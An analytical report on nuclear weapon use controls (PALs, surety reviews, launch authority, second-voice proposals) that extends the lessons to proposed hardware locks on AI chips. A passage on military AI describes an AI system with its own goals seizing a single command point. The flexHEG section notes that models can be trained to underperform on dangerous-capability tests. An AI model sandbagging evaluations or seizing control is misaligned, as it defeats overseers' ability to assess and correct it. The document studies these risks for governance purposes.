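American officials had a selfish reason to share PALs, since an unauthorized launch by another country could start a war even if the United States locked its own weapons well. Harold Agnew, who had promoted the first American locks, thought preventing unauthorized use mattered most, whether the weapons belonged to India, Pakistan, China or Iran. The Kirkpatrick committee also supported transferring selected safety and control technology, case by case.

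France was one of the first countries to receive help, in the early 1970s. It had reason to worry about its own officers. By one account, when French generals in Algeria rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, the government had no lock to rely on and set off a nuclear device there to keep it out of the military's hands.

The Americans used what they called "negative guidance" to avoid legal limits on sharing weapons technology. French scientists described their work on locks, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. The Americans handed over no designs, but their corrections narrowed the French scientists' search. Little is publicly known about the locks that France eventually built.

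Accounts of this arrangement usually cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, as the legal obstacle. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to help non-nuclear states make nuclear weapons. Since a PAL can be deep inside a warhead, advice on installing one could amount to advice on designing the warhead. The treaty is a more obvious obstacle with Pakistan than with France, because it counts as nuclear powers only countries that tested a weapon before 1967. France had done so, but Pakistan counts as a non-nuclear state despite having nuclear weapons.

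China asked for help with PALs in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it thought explaining the locks would reveal too much about American warheads. The most secure locks are probably the hardest to share, because designers build them into the weapon itself. A simple combination lock would reveal much less but also do less to stop a capable thief.

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered sharing PALs with Pakistan. Many government experts were in favour because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was the most vulnerable to terrorists, but the government decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons. An American promise would not have settled this, because Pakistan would have had to understand the device well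 enough to be sure that nothing was hidden in it. Each detail the Americans revealed to reassure Pakistan would have given away more about their own designs.

Sharing locks could also have given thieves more chances to steal a weapon. If locks had made Pakistan's leaders as willing to disperse their weapons as American leaders had been in Europe, Pakistan might have moved more of them out of storage in a crisis.

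The United States gave Pakistan other help instead. In November 2007, The New York Times revealed that Washington had spent about $100 million since 2001 on a secret programme to protect the Pakistani arsenal. The helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detection devices and training it provided strengthened the guards around the weapons, but could not stop an insider who already had access to one. Pakistan is thought to have built its own version of the PAL to stop insiders, and American officials said at the time that they believed its weapons were secure.

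## How does anyone know that the controls work?

Pakistani officials distrusted the idea of an American lock partly because they could not inspect it fully. The American public cannot inspect the locks either, so it has to trust people with security clearances who review the weapons in secret. These reviewers deserve more trust if they are independent of the designers and if someone has to act when they find a flaw. Until 1957 the United States had very little independent review of nuclear weapon safety.

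### When designers checked their own work

In the early 1950s the military services wrote the requirements for nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories designed weapons to meet them. The 1953 agreement that divided the work did not address safety, security or use control. At Sandia each weapon had its own project group, and Stevens described the groups' autonomy as essentially absolute.

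Sandia had fairly independent assessors for reliability, who from 1951 worked in a single organization partly separate from the engineers who ran the projects. But for electrical safety it relied on a coordinating group of the project supervisors themselves. Around 1955 two of them disagreed about how many switches should keep power away from a bomb's firing circuits. Don Cotter wanted one on the low-voltage side and another on the high-voltage side, while Lee Hollingsworth wanted only the low-voltage switch. Nobody in the group was independent enough to settle the question, so both designs went into the stockpile. Hollingsworth's projects included the Mark 39, the type of bomb that later fell at Goldsboro, where a single low-voltage switch prevented a disaster.

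Deadlines made matters worse. When Del Olson, a design engineer, had repeated problems producing a safety switch, Sandia's vice president for development told him the schedule could not slip. Stevens took this to mean that management would accept some loss of safety to meet the deadline. Olson's team fixed the switch in time, but Sandia had no independent safety reviewer who could have held the weapon back if they had failed.

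Soldiers discovered some flaws only by using the equipment. As an Army officer in 1952 or 1953, Stevens saw a technician pull the arming plug out of a training warhead to make it safe after noticing an abnormal reading. This sent current to the detonators, which were inert. On a real warhead, the explosives would have killed the crew. Furious officers went to Sandia to complain, but Stevens did not know what, if anything, the designers did about it.

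### The Klee committee and its successors

The change came from outside the laboratory. In early 1957 Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, visited the base for a briefing on new weapons. Designers had begun sealing the nuclear material permanently inside the weapon and relying on electrical devices for safety, and Quarles reportedly worried about what this meant for a new air-defence missile. His concern led the military to create a board of officers under William Klee, a Navy captain. Klee was reportedly close to retirement, which may have made it easier for him to offend people. In about six weeks the board examined 14 weapon projects and made 18 recommendations, some calling for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs.

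Some people at Sandia accused the board of nit-picking and "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratories spent a year working out changes, which they set out in four reports to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The board was not completely independent, because Cotter had advised it unofficially and Sandia then gave him the job of responding to its findings.

The Air Force soon had its own safety study group, whose criticism in January 1958 prompted Sandia to put motion switches into missile warheads. By 1960 such studies were a regular part of the programme. Independent assessment within Sandia grew more slowly, and the laboratory had no surety assessment centre with its own director until 1991. A 1980 study recommended that the two departments form a joint committee on safety, security and use control, but they never did. In 1987 the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body that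 Congress had created, took on the task.

Stevens concluded that sound assessment had depended on support from managers at every level and on assessors who had some independence and knew the technology deeply, as well as the methods of assessment. Independence and knowledge can conflict, because insiders may be more likely than outsiders to find a flaw but are less free to report it. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA) failed to find the code of Sandia's first electromechanical lock, but one of Sandia's own engineers succeeded.

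### The reviews today

The Defense Department reviews complete weapon systems, including the missiles, aircraft and crews. The Department of Energy reviews the design and production of the weapons and any work its own staff and contractors do on them. The Energy Department's current orders call the Defense Department the Department of War.

The military reviews follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last changed in 2021. The main reviewer is a surety group of experienced officers and officials from several organizations. Members must not be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the weapon system under review.

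| Check | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety studies of a new weapon system | Surety group | During development and before the system enters service |
| Operational review, including watching crews at work | Surety group | In the second year, then at least every five years |
| Special safety study | Surety group | As needed, for example after an accident or a major change |
| Inspection of a nuclear unit | Military service | At least every 24 months |
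| Analysis of possible unauthorized launches | Military service | Once the design is detailed enough, then after changes |
| Review of the risk of deliberate misuse | Department of Energy and its contractors | "Periodically" |

To protect members who disagree with the majority, every member signs the report, nobody may change it afterwards except to correct administrative errors, and dissenters can add a signed minority opinion in the same format as the main findings. The military service must accept or reject each recommendation and give its reasons, and it reports every year on unfinished corrections. If the group finds a hazard, its chair may recommend stopping operations immediately.

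However, the group can only make recommendations. The service responsible for the weapon convenes the group, chooses its chair and disbands it after accepting its report. The group may draft rules that let operations continue despite a known vulnerability. This may be sensible if withdrawing the weapon would leave a gap in the country's defences, but it means that a weapon may still have a serious known weakness after a completed review.

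The Department of Energy provides a second opinion. Under its *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), the department's nuclear weapons agency has a voting member in the surety group, and disputes that the departments cannot settle go to the Nuclear Weapons Council. But the agency cannot veto new safety rules. The Defense Department has to resolve critical comments from the Joint Staff, which serves the Joint Chiefs, before approving the rules. It only has to consider comments from the Department of Energy.

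Inside the Department of Energy, the controls against accidents get closer independent scrutiny than the controls against misuse. The department's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires two independent measures against every credible chain of events that could lead to an accidental nuclear detonation during work on a weapon. For deliberate misuse, it requires "positive measures" but does not specify how many. The Chief of Defense Nuclear Safety, a separate official, independently oversees the evaluations of accident safety, but the order gives that official no such role for use control.

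Local managers must base their use-control audits on "competent, independent reviews". But under the Department of Energy's use-control order, the official who manages the stockpile both directs the assessment of use control and accepts any remaining risk on the weapons programme's behalf. This makes one person clearly accountable, though it also lets someone who must keep the weapons in service decide whether a weakness is tolerable.

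The assessors do have figures for how long a lock should hold. A classified attachment to the Department of Energy's surety order gives minimum delay times and more ambitious targets for new and refurbished weapons. Outsiders therefore know that a standard exists, but not how demanding it is or whether a particular weapon meets it.

### Who tries to defeat the controls?

Reviewers can look for weaknesses on paper, or they can have a skilled team, often called a red team, try to defeat the controls. The public rules describe paper reviews in much more detail. In an unauthorized launch analysis, the Department of Defense examines how people might get around the safeguards of an entire weapon system, including the launch platform and support equipment. The Department of Energy's evaluations also cover the test equipment, tools and production lines that someone could use to tamper with a part.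 Its public use-control order does not mention red teams.

The historical record contains some evidence of such teams. Stevens's history lists Sandia's specialists in "adversary simulation" from 1961 to 1981 and covers studies of deliberate unauthorized launch for Army weapons in 1984 and 1985. In January 1981 the two departments agreed on joint procedures for assessing use control, which the Department of Energy still cites. The public documents do not show how often teams attack real locks, how much they know beforehand or how often they succeed.

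Without those details, a statement that a lock has passed its tests means little. The Defense Department also runs exercises in which a team plays attackers trying to reach a weapon. These exercises test the guards and fences, so a site could do well even if its locks were poor.

Digital equipment has added new ways to attack the controls. In late 2024 the Pentagon revised its four basic surety standards, which had not changed substantively since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) now covers unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means". It makes the NSA responsible for helping find vulnerabilities in the systems' software and hardware. The Pentagon's testing office carries out independent cybersecurity assessments.

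Secrecy also limits what reviewers can see. The chair of a surety group may receive information about specific security vulnerabilities, but other members see it only if they need it for their work. The group's open findings leave out conclusions from discussions of these vulnerabilities. A member could therefore sign a report that a weapon meets the standards without knowing its most serious weakness.

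### Reviews from outside

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a permanent outside reviewer. Its staff monitor work on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas, among other sites, but its job is to protect health and safety, not to judge how well the locks work. It also depends on the Department of Energy for information. According to HSToday, a 2018 department order placed limits on the board's access that the Government Accountability Office could not find in the law. The department replaced the order in June 2020.

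Defense Secretary Dick Cheney commissioned the Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction review of 1990–92, which looked directly at use control. Jeane Kirkpatrick led its advisory committee, and the Pentagon apparently followed the committee's advice on coded controls for missile submarines.

That result shows that an outside review can question whether the existing standards are enough. For three decades, the regular reviews had not led the Navy to lock its submarine missiles. The surety standards call for measures to prevent an unauthorized launch but don't specify a coded lock, so reviewers could accept crew procedures as sufficient. Kirkpatrick's committee was free to ask whether the Navy should have locks even if its submarines already met the standards.

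Congress required another independent review in its defence legislation for 2022. It covers command, communications and warning systems as well as the weapons, and little about its findings is public.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. The organization defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on the protection of nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. It argued that earlier reviews had assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. AI, it warned, may undermine both assumptions. It was also concerned that AI used in intelligence analysis and decision support could mislead a leader with a wrong assessment even if every lock worked.

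The staff who operate the controls may also need more attention, because a review of the hardware alone would miss attacks that target them. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and warned that adversaries could use commercial data to identify people with nuclear duties, then deceive or extort them through their private phones and accounts. They recommended that Congress set up a national commission on nuclear security innovation.

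### What an official assurance is worth

Officials have good reasons for secrecy, since a published list of a lock's weaknesses would help thieves defeat it. But secrecy leaves the public with little except official assurances, which are informative only if officials would be unlikely to give them about a bad lock.

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a lock is good, which is odds of four to one, and that officials would always vouch for a good lock. If officials vouch for this one, the outsider should divide those odds by the chance that they would vouch for a bad lock.

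| Chance that officials would vouch for a bad lock | Outsider's confidence after the assurance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 98% |

An official assurance that the controls work adds almost nothing if officials would nearly always give it, even if the controls were flawed. They might do so because they are hiding a flaw or because their reviewers missed it.

Expensive corrections are better evidence than assurances, because an organization that only wanted to look good would avoid them. Sandia changed its designs after the Klee committee, and later got production of the flawed Walleye bomb stopped. But both examples concern accidents. Fewer public examples concern coded locks, and Stevens left the outcomes of some contentious episodes to the classified version of his history. Foreign governments have even less evidence that the controls work.

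Elected officials can see more than the public. The Department of Defense prepares annual surety reports for the President or Congress when directed. But the military services supply much of the risk information for these reports, so elected officials still depend partly on the organizations they are supposed to be checking.

### Would a machine-checked proof be better?

A machine-checked proof could remove some of this dependence on trust, because outsiders could recheck it themselves.

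An imaginary lock can be closed, open or disabled. It starts closed, the right code opens it, and a tenth wrong code disables it permanently. The claim to prove is that the lock opens only if someone enters the right code before the tenth wrong one. The claim is true at the start because the lock is closed. Checking each possible state and input shows that if the claim is true before an input, it is still true afterwards. The claim therefore holds for input sequences of any length, which even a thousand failed attacks on a real lock could not show.

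But the proof covers only the model. If the real lock's count of wrong codes reset whenever a technician changed the battery, the lock would allow more than ten wrong tries even though the proof was still correct. The model also leaves out the wiring, so the proof doesn't rule out an intruder bypassing the lock. Engineers could add the battery and the wiring to the model, but someone would have to judge when it was complete, and that takes the same kind of expertise that surety groups need.

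Publishing the proof would also mean publishing the rule and enough of the design for outsiders to check it. This could be acceptable for a lock whose security depends only on its code, but PALs also rely on hiding how their protection against tampering works. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so in principle a laboratory could use one to show that a secret design obeys a public rule.

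Outsiders would still need evidence that the weapon in the vault matched the design. The Department of Energy requires checks on stockpiled weapons to confirm that their use-control parts meet requirements and that nobody has altered them. Only people with clearances can carry out those checks or see the detailed results.

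## Do the controls check who gives the order, or what is ordered?

Nearly all the coded controls on US nuclear weapons check who gives an order. The President's card, a crew's sealed authenticator and the code for a PAL are all evidence that an order came from someone entitled to give it. None of them tests whether the order is lawful, sane or based on true information. If a President ordered an attack because of a false warning, every code would still match. Proof-checking hardware would instead test the command against a rule and ignore who sent it.

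### One person's authority

Air Force doctrine gives the President "sole authority for the execution and termination of nuclear operations". In *NC3 Decision Making*, Wellerstein (2019) traced this policy to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his explicit permission. It became formal policy in 1948. No American law specifies who may order the use of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act covers only their transfer from civilian to military custody.

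Truman's officials expected generals to be more willing than civilians to use the bomb, so they saw a single civilian decision-maker as a safeguard. Wellerstein thought they were probably right until at least the 1960s, when Presidents several times resisted more bellicose military advice. But a system built on the fear of unauthorized use by subordinates does little to restrain the President. In an earlier article, *The President and the Bomb* (2016), he wrote that people who ask what would stop a President from starting a nuclear war have the logic backwards, because the system exists to ensure that the President can. The President should consult advisers but does not need their consent. Many people believed that the Secretary of Defense had to pass on the order and could block it, until William Perry, a former secretary, confirmed that a determined President could bypass the secretary.

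The codes also tie each strike to the President less closely than they seem to. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that a President who orders a limited strike releases a selective code, which unlocks only the chosen missiles for the chosen targets. A President who fears losing contact might also approve back-up strikes, or release a universal code that unlocks all the land-based and submarine missiles. Crews and command posts could then fire more weapons without new authentication. If the President later decided to stop, the missiles would stay unlocked until the National Security Agency issued new codes and people physically delivered them, and some submarines might take weeks to return to port.

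### Eisenhower's advance permission

President Dwight Eisenhower gave several senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. He signed the authorization in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive. The commanders included the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

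The instructions specified who could act and in what circumstances. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the situations that qualified, including a submarine launching missiles at the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad. Permission lasted only until the commander could contact the President or a successor. But a conventional attack could qualify, so if Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own judgement.

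Eisenhower tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he sent a senior Pentagon official to make sure the commanders all understood the text the same way. He thought letting a local commander decide would be going too far. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

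The instructions to the Atlantic commander also contained a procedure for authenticating that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. This procedure checked a fact rather than the sender of an order, though much of the text is still classified. The commander had to judge whether the other conditions held. A lock could not have helped with that, because it opens the same way whether or not the commander has judged the situation correctly.

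### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane President. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force immediately took him off the course. It told him that he had no "need to know" how to tell whether an order was lawful, and Hering replied that he did need to know because he was a human being.

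Hering told an Air Force board of inquiry that his oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders. He was not refusing to launch, but he said in an interview that an officer turning the key could not really know whether he was keeping that oath. The board ruled against him, and he had to leave the Air Force after two years of appeals. Decades later, he said he would ask the question again.

The Air Force had a reason to remove Hering. If launch crews began to second-guess orders, Wellerstein wrote, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate, and deterrence depends on the enemy believing it would. Two officers underground also know very little about why an order was given. But removing Hering did not answer his question, which Slate's article put as "Who authenticates the authenticator?" The codes authenticate the order but don't test the judgment of the person who gives it.

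As Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check any unusual orders from the President with him first. Wellerstein doubted the story and thought such an instruction would have been unconstitutional. A reader responded by quoting Schlesinger's New York Times obituary, which said he had confirmed it years later. Even if he gave the instruction, this informal check depended on one official's willingness to exceed his authority.

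### What comes closest to checking the order itself?

An environmental sensing device checks more than a code does, because it responds to what is happening to the weapon. But it tests only whether the weapon is being delivered as designed, and a missile launched on a false warning accelerates just as it would in a justified attack. The selective code also limits a crew to the option that the President chose, but it does not test whether that choice was a good one.

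Officers who refuse an illegal order come closer to checking what is ordered. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, testified at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on launch authority in November 2017 (transcript published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). He said that the military "does not blindly follow orders" and that a nuclear order has to meet the same legal tests as any other. The attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order.

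According to Kehler, senior leaders, including the head of Strategic Command, are responsible for applying these tests. Launch crews, he wrote, must have complete confidence that their superiors have enforced the law at every stage, from choosing targets to the President's order. The official answer to Hering is, in effect, that someone more senior has already checked that the order is lawful. But a lawful order can still come from a President who is unwell or misinformed.

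Wellerstein doubted that the legal test would stop many orders. The US government has long held that many uses of nuclear weapons would comply with the laws of war, and it has drawn up large war plans on that basis. He also read the testimony as showing that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with a President who insisted. He thought that a mentally ill President could be subtler and more methodical than people who rely on refusal tend to imagine, since they picture an obviously insane order given out of the blue. He thought that a sane President might also overreact in a crisis or follow bad advice. In either case, officers would have to decide within minutes whether an authentic and arguably legal order was too unwise to obey, after years of drilling to carry out orders quickly.

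It is even harder to check whether an order rests on true information, because the mistake may happen before anyone gives the order. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computerized warning of an American missile launch and decided not to alert his superiors because he believed, correctly, that the warning was false (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). If he had passed it on and his leaders had ordered an attack, the codes on that order would have been genuine. Petrov's judgement provided a kind of check that the locks do not, but nobody had designed it into the system, and another officer might have reported the launch.

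Peter Feaver, who also testified in 2017, told the senators that in nuclear command "hardware is trumped by software, and software is trumped by wetware". He used "software" to mean rules and procedures, such as those for releasing PAL codes, and "wetware" to mean people. Engineers have been able to build a launch system without people for decades, but Feaver thought that would be extremely foolish, because people can catch mistakes as well as make them.

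### A second voice at the top

If officers can refuse an order anyway, Wellerstein asked, "why not formalize it?" His paper reviewed several proposals that would require the President to get someone else's agreement:

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Dellums, a member of Congress, 1972 | Congress | First use of nuclear weapons |
| Jeremy Stone, Federation of American Scientists, 1975 | A majority of about a dozen congressional leaders | First use |
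| Edward Markey and Ted Lieu, members of Congress, 2017 | Congress, in a declaration of war that expressly authorizes the strike | First use |
| Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, 2018 | The next two people in the presidential line of succession | Nuclear orders, unless the two are out of reach in a crisis |
| Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, 2018 | The Attorney General, who would certify that the order is legal | Nuclear orders |
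| A formal version of what many people assume already exists | The Secretary of Defense | Nuclear orders |

Only Betts and Waxman's proposal would have the second person apply a stated rule. The others would extend the two-person rule to the top of the chain of command and let the second person judge the order on any grounds.

Some other nuclear powers may already work this way, though Wellerstein warned that the evidence is thin. In France, by one account, the President holds half of the codes and a senior military aide the other half. Israel may require both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree, with another minister standing in when one person holds both offices. In Russia, the President, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a device for authorizing a strike, and apparently at least two of them must authorize it. China appears to require the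 heads of two committees to agree, but in 2019 the same man led both, which removed the check.

The main objection to requiring a second person's agreement is that it could take too long. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, which leaves a President only minutes to decide whether to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. The proposals deal with this by covering only first use or by letting the President decide alone when the others can't be reached. But someone has to determine that the others can't be reached, and a President who wants to avoid them has a reason to do so early. Bruce Blair suggested removing the time pressure instead, by giving up the land-based missiles and relying on weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate later.

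Critics also argue that requiring a second person's consent would weaken deterrence, because an enemy might hope to paralyse the United States by killing one of the people who had to agree, or might expect them to disagree. Kehler told the senators that changes could have "profound implications for deterrence", and that conflicting signals could confuse or paralyse the forces at a critical moment. Feaver thought that requiring extra officials to certify an order raised constitutional questions about taking over the President's powers. All three witnesses urged caution about any change, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*.

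Wellerstein replied that existing controls already give up some speed and certainty for safety. Military commanders at times resisted PALs because of that loss, but the United States adopted them anyway. He considered the constitutional question far from settled, since the Constitution divides the war powers between the President and Congress. Kehler's position also has some tension in it. If officers really might refuse an order, an enemy already has to allow for that, and an informal veto is less predictable than a written one. The chance of refusal could instead be too small to affect deterrence, but then it would not be much of a safeguard either.

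The proposals also have weaknesses. Congress would probably never agree to a first strike, so Wellerstein regarded the bills requiring its consent as disguised bans on first use. Members of Congress have sometimes been more warlike than the President. If a group makes the decision, its members may fall into groupthink when the group is small or feel no responsibility when it is large. Rules that cover only first use might leave a President unchecked after a terrorist attack with a nuclear device, or after a small hostile state fired a single missile that failed in flight.

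### Why commanders accept some controls and resist others

A military that replaces officers with AI systems could lose any chance that someone will refuse an order. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes an early version, in which one crewed aircraft directs several drones that replace human wingmen. The drones will not question a strange order, as human pilots might have. Other AI systems could then direct groups of drones, and more AI systems could direct those, until one person or machine controlled a decisive share of the force. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or an AI system with goals of its own would then have to capture only that one point.

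Torges took three safeguards from nuclear command:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication and on hardening the systems that carry orders.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one person or machine can reach, and avoids a single flaw common to all of it.
- **Soundness of command** checks the orders from the top. Either more than one party has to agree before the force acts, or subordinates can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

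PALs and sealed authenticators provide integrity, and giving each batch of weapons its own code provides containment. The second-voice proposals and the duty to refuse illegal orders address soundness.

Torges argued that commanders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, because both protect their control of the force from hackers and misaligned systems. Soundness limits the commanders themselves, and they usually have to agree to it before it can be introduced. The record of American presidents supports this. Presidents backed locks that kept others from using the weapons without presidential authorization, while most of the proposals to give someone else a say in the president's decision came from legislators, scientists and academics.

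Below the President, the record is less encouraging for integrity controls. The Joint Chiefs, the Strategic Air Command and the Navy all resisted coded locks or did without them for years, because the locks protected the President's control by reducing the services' freedom. An AI company or a military service might resist integrity controls in the same way if someone else held the keys. But if the accounts of France, Russia and Israel are right, leaders do sometimes accept another person having a say in the decision.

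### A rule in place of a commander

The hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed would reject any command that lacked a valid proof, even if the command came from the head of state. It would therefore enforce a form of soundness without needing an officer to refuse.

Suppose a drone may strike only inside a 10-kilometre square and at least 0.5 kilometres from a hospital. The hospital is at (6, 3), measured in kilometres from one corner of the square. The drone's real commander sends a signed order to strike (6.3, 3.2). That is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36 kilometres, from the hospital, so the order has a valid signature but breaks the rule. An intruder without the signing key then orders a strike at (8, 7). That is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 kilometres, from the hospital, so this order meets the rule but has no valid signature.

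| Command | Device that checks only the signature | Device that checks only the proof | Device that checks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander orders a strike 0.36 km from the hospital | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Intruder orders a strike 4.5 km from the hospital | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Commander orders a strike 4.5 km from the hospital | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A device that checks only the proof would let anyone who could reach it strike anywhere the rule allows. If the commander's own troops were at (8, 7) and the rule did not mention them, an intruder could turn the drone on them. Checking both who gives the order and what is ordered blocks this attack and the strike near the hospital, but it adds another way for a valid order to fail, so the always/never dilemma remains.

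Even a command that passes both checks may be wrong. The proof concerns coordinates on a map, so if the hospital has moved, the drone can obey the rule and still hit it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warned that AI tools that advise commanders can cause troops to misidentify targets even when a person is formally in control. If the proof relied on such a tool's output, the command would contain the same mistake.

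The commander can also easily get around the check by changing the minimum distance from 0.5 kilometres to 0.3. The strike near the hospital then meets the rule, and the device accepts a correct proof that it does. Whoever can edit that number now controls the drone. The device therefore has to check who is changing the rule, which again requires signatures and keys, with all the custody problems of PAL codes. Eisenhower faced a similar problem with his instructions. Because he gave his permission in advance, commanders would have relied on the wording instead of a decision from him, and an imprecise phrase could have started a war.

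Allies may also disagree about the number. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) asked whose limit should apply when two NATO members share an autonomous weapon system but have different thresholds for lethal action. He proposed that each country declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the system enters service, so that if one required 0.5 kilometres and the other 0.3, they would discover the conflict in advance. A device could require proof that a strike satisfies both countries' rules, but then the stricter limit would always apply, and either ally could block a strike that the other considered lawful and urgent.

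Designers must also decide what happens when the two checks disagree. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute described a control layer for autonomous weapons with four possible outcomes: act, hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort. The drone could abort when a signature is missing and hand the decision to a human when a signed order breaks the rule. But if that human is the commander who sent the order, the rule is only a warning. It would restrain the commander only if someone else held the power to override or rewrite it, and by Torges's reasoning commanders are least likely to accept this version.

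## What would comparable locks on AI hardware do?

Researchers have proposed four main kinds of lock for AI hardware: shared votes over large training runs, chip licences that expire, a supervising processor sealed in with each chip, and devices that accept only commands with a proof attached. As of December 2026, no government required any of them. Some companies use software to track where chips are. The bill closest to passing in the US Congress would require tracking or inspections, not a lock.

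| Proposal | What it would lock | Who would hold the key | When it would refuse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared votes over training runs | Groups of chips big enough to train a leading model | Several parties, such as regulators and auditors | A required party has not approved the run | Proposed |
| Expiring operating licences | Each chip | The regulator that signs the licences | The licence has lapsed | Proposed |
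| Supervising processor in a sealed enclosure | Everything that passes in and out of a chip | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states | The work breaks a rule, an update is overdue, or someone has tampered with the enclosure | Proposed, though some of the parts exist |
| Proof-checking hardware | Any machine built to require proofs | Nobody needs a key to give a command, but someone has to control the rule | The command has no valid proof | Proposed, though proof-checking software exists |

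### Votes and vetoes over training runs

Sastry and colleagues focused on chips because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, which makes them hard to control. Chips are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model often takes thousands of them. A lock on large groups of chips would therefore follow Bellovin's rule of blocking a path that every use has to take. However, some small, specialized models might be dangerous too, and those could be trained without encountering the lock.

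How well shared control would work depends on how many parties have to agree. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five parties vote independently, and that each wrongly rejects a safe run 5 percent of the time and wrongly approves a dangerous one 20 percent of the time.

| Rule | Chance of blocking a safe run | Chance of allowing a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 5% | 20% |
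| Any three of five must approve | 0.1% | 6% |
| All five must approve | 23% | 0.03% |

Giving every party a veto is the best protection against a dangerous run, but it would also stop nearly a quarter of the safe ones. Requiring three votes out of five would stop more dangerous runs and fewer safe ones than a single regulator would. This advantage would shrink if all five parties relied on the same safety test.

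A party with a veto might also use it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as holding back a rival or demanding something in return for its vote. Sastry and colleagues listed the concentration of power among the main risks of controlling AI through chips, and they disagreed among themselves about which of their proposed mechanisms would be desirable. They recommended exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls periodically, and using advance controls only for risks that justify them.

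### Licences that expire

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed expiring operating licences for AI chips. The idea resembles the remote enforcement that Sastry and colleagues outlined.

A PAL keeps a warhead locked until its crew receives a code, which they need only if they are ordered to use the weapon. A chip with an expiring licence would run until a renewal failed to arrive, so its owner would need new permission repeatedly during ordinary business.

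The regulator would have to choose how long each licence lasts. Suppose that licences last 90 days, that chips renew them on the last day, and that the regulator stops renewing a chip's licence as soon as smugglers take it. A smuggled chip would keep working for 45 days on average. With one-day licences it would work for only half a day on average, but if the regulator's computers failed for a day, every licensed chip would stop. If chips renewed their 90-day licences with 30 days left, they could keep working through a 30-day failure, but a smuggled chip would then work for 60 days on average.

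The scheme also needs a clock or counter that the owner cannot reset. Otherwise the owner could keep an old licence valid indefinitely by turning the clock back, without forging the regulator's signature.

### A supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more elaborate device called a flexHEG. It would enclose an AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case. The guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, where it could see all the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt the data, and sign statements about what the chip had done.

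In its simplest use, the guarantee processor would help a company or government prove a claim to a rival, without locking anything. The company or government could show, for example, that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or how the model worked. The owner or an authority could also set the processor to enforce a rule. It might block large computations without a current licence, or halt a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues acknowledged that such tests were hard to make reliable, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them.

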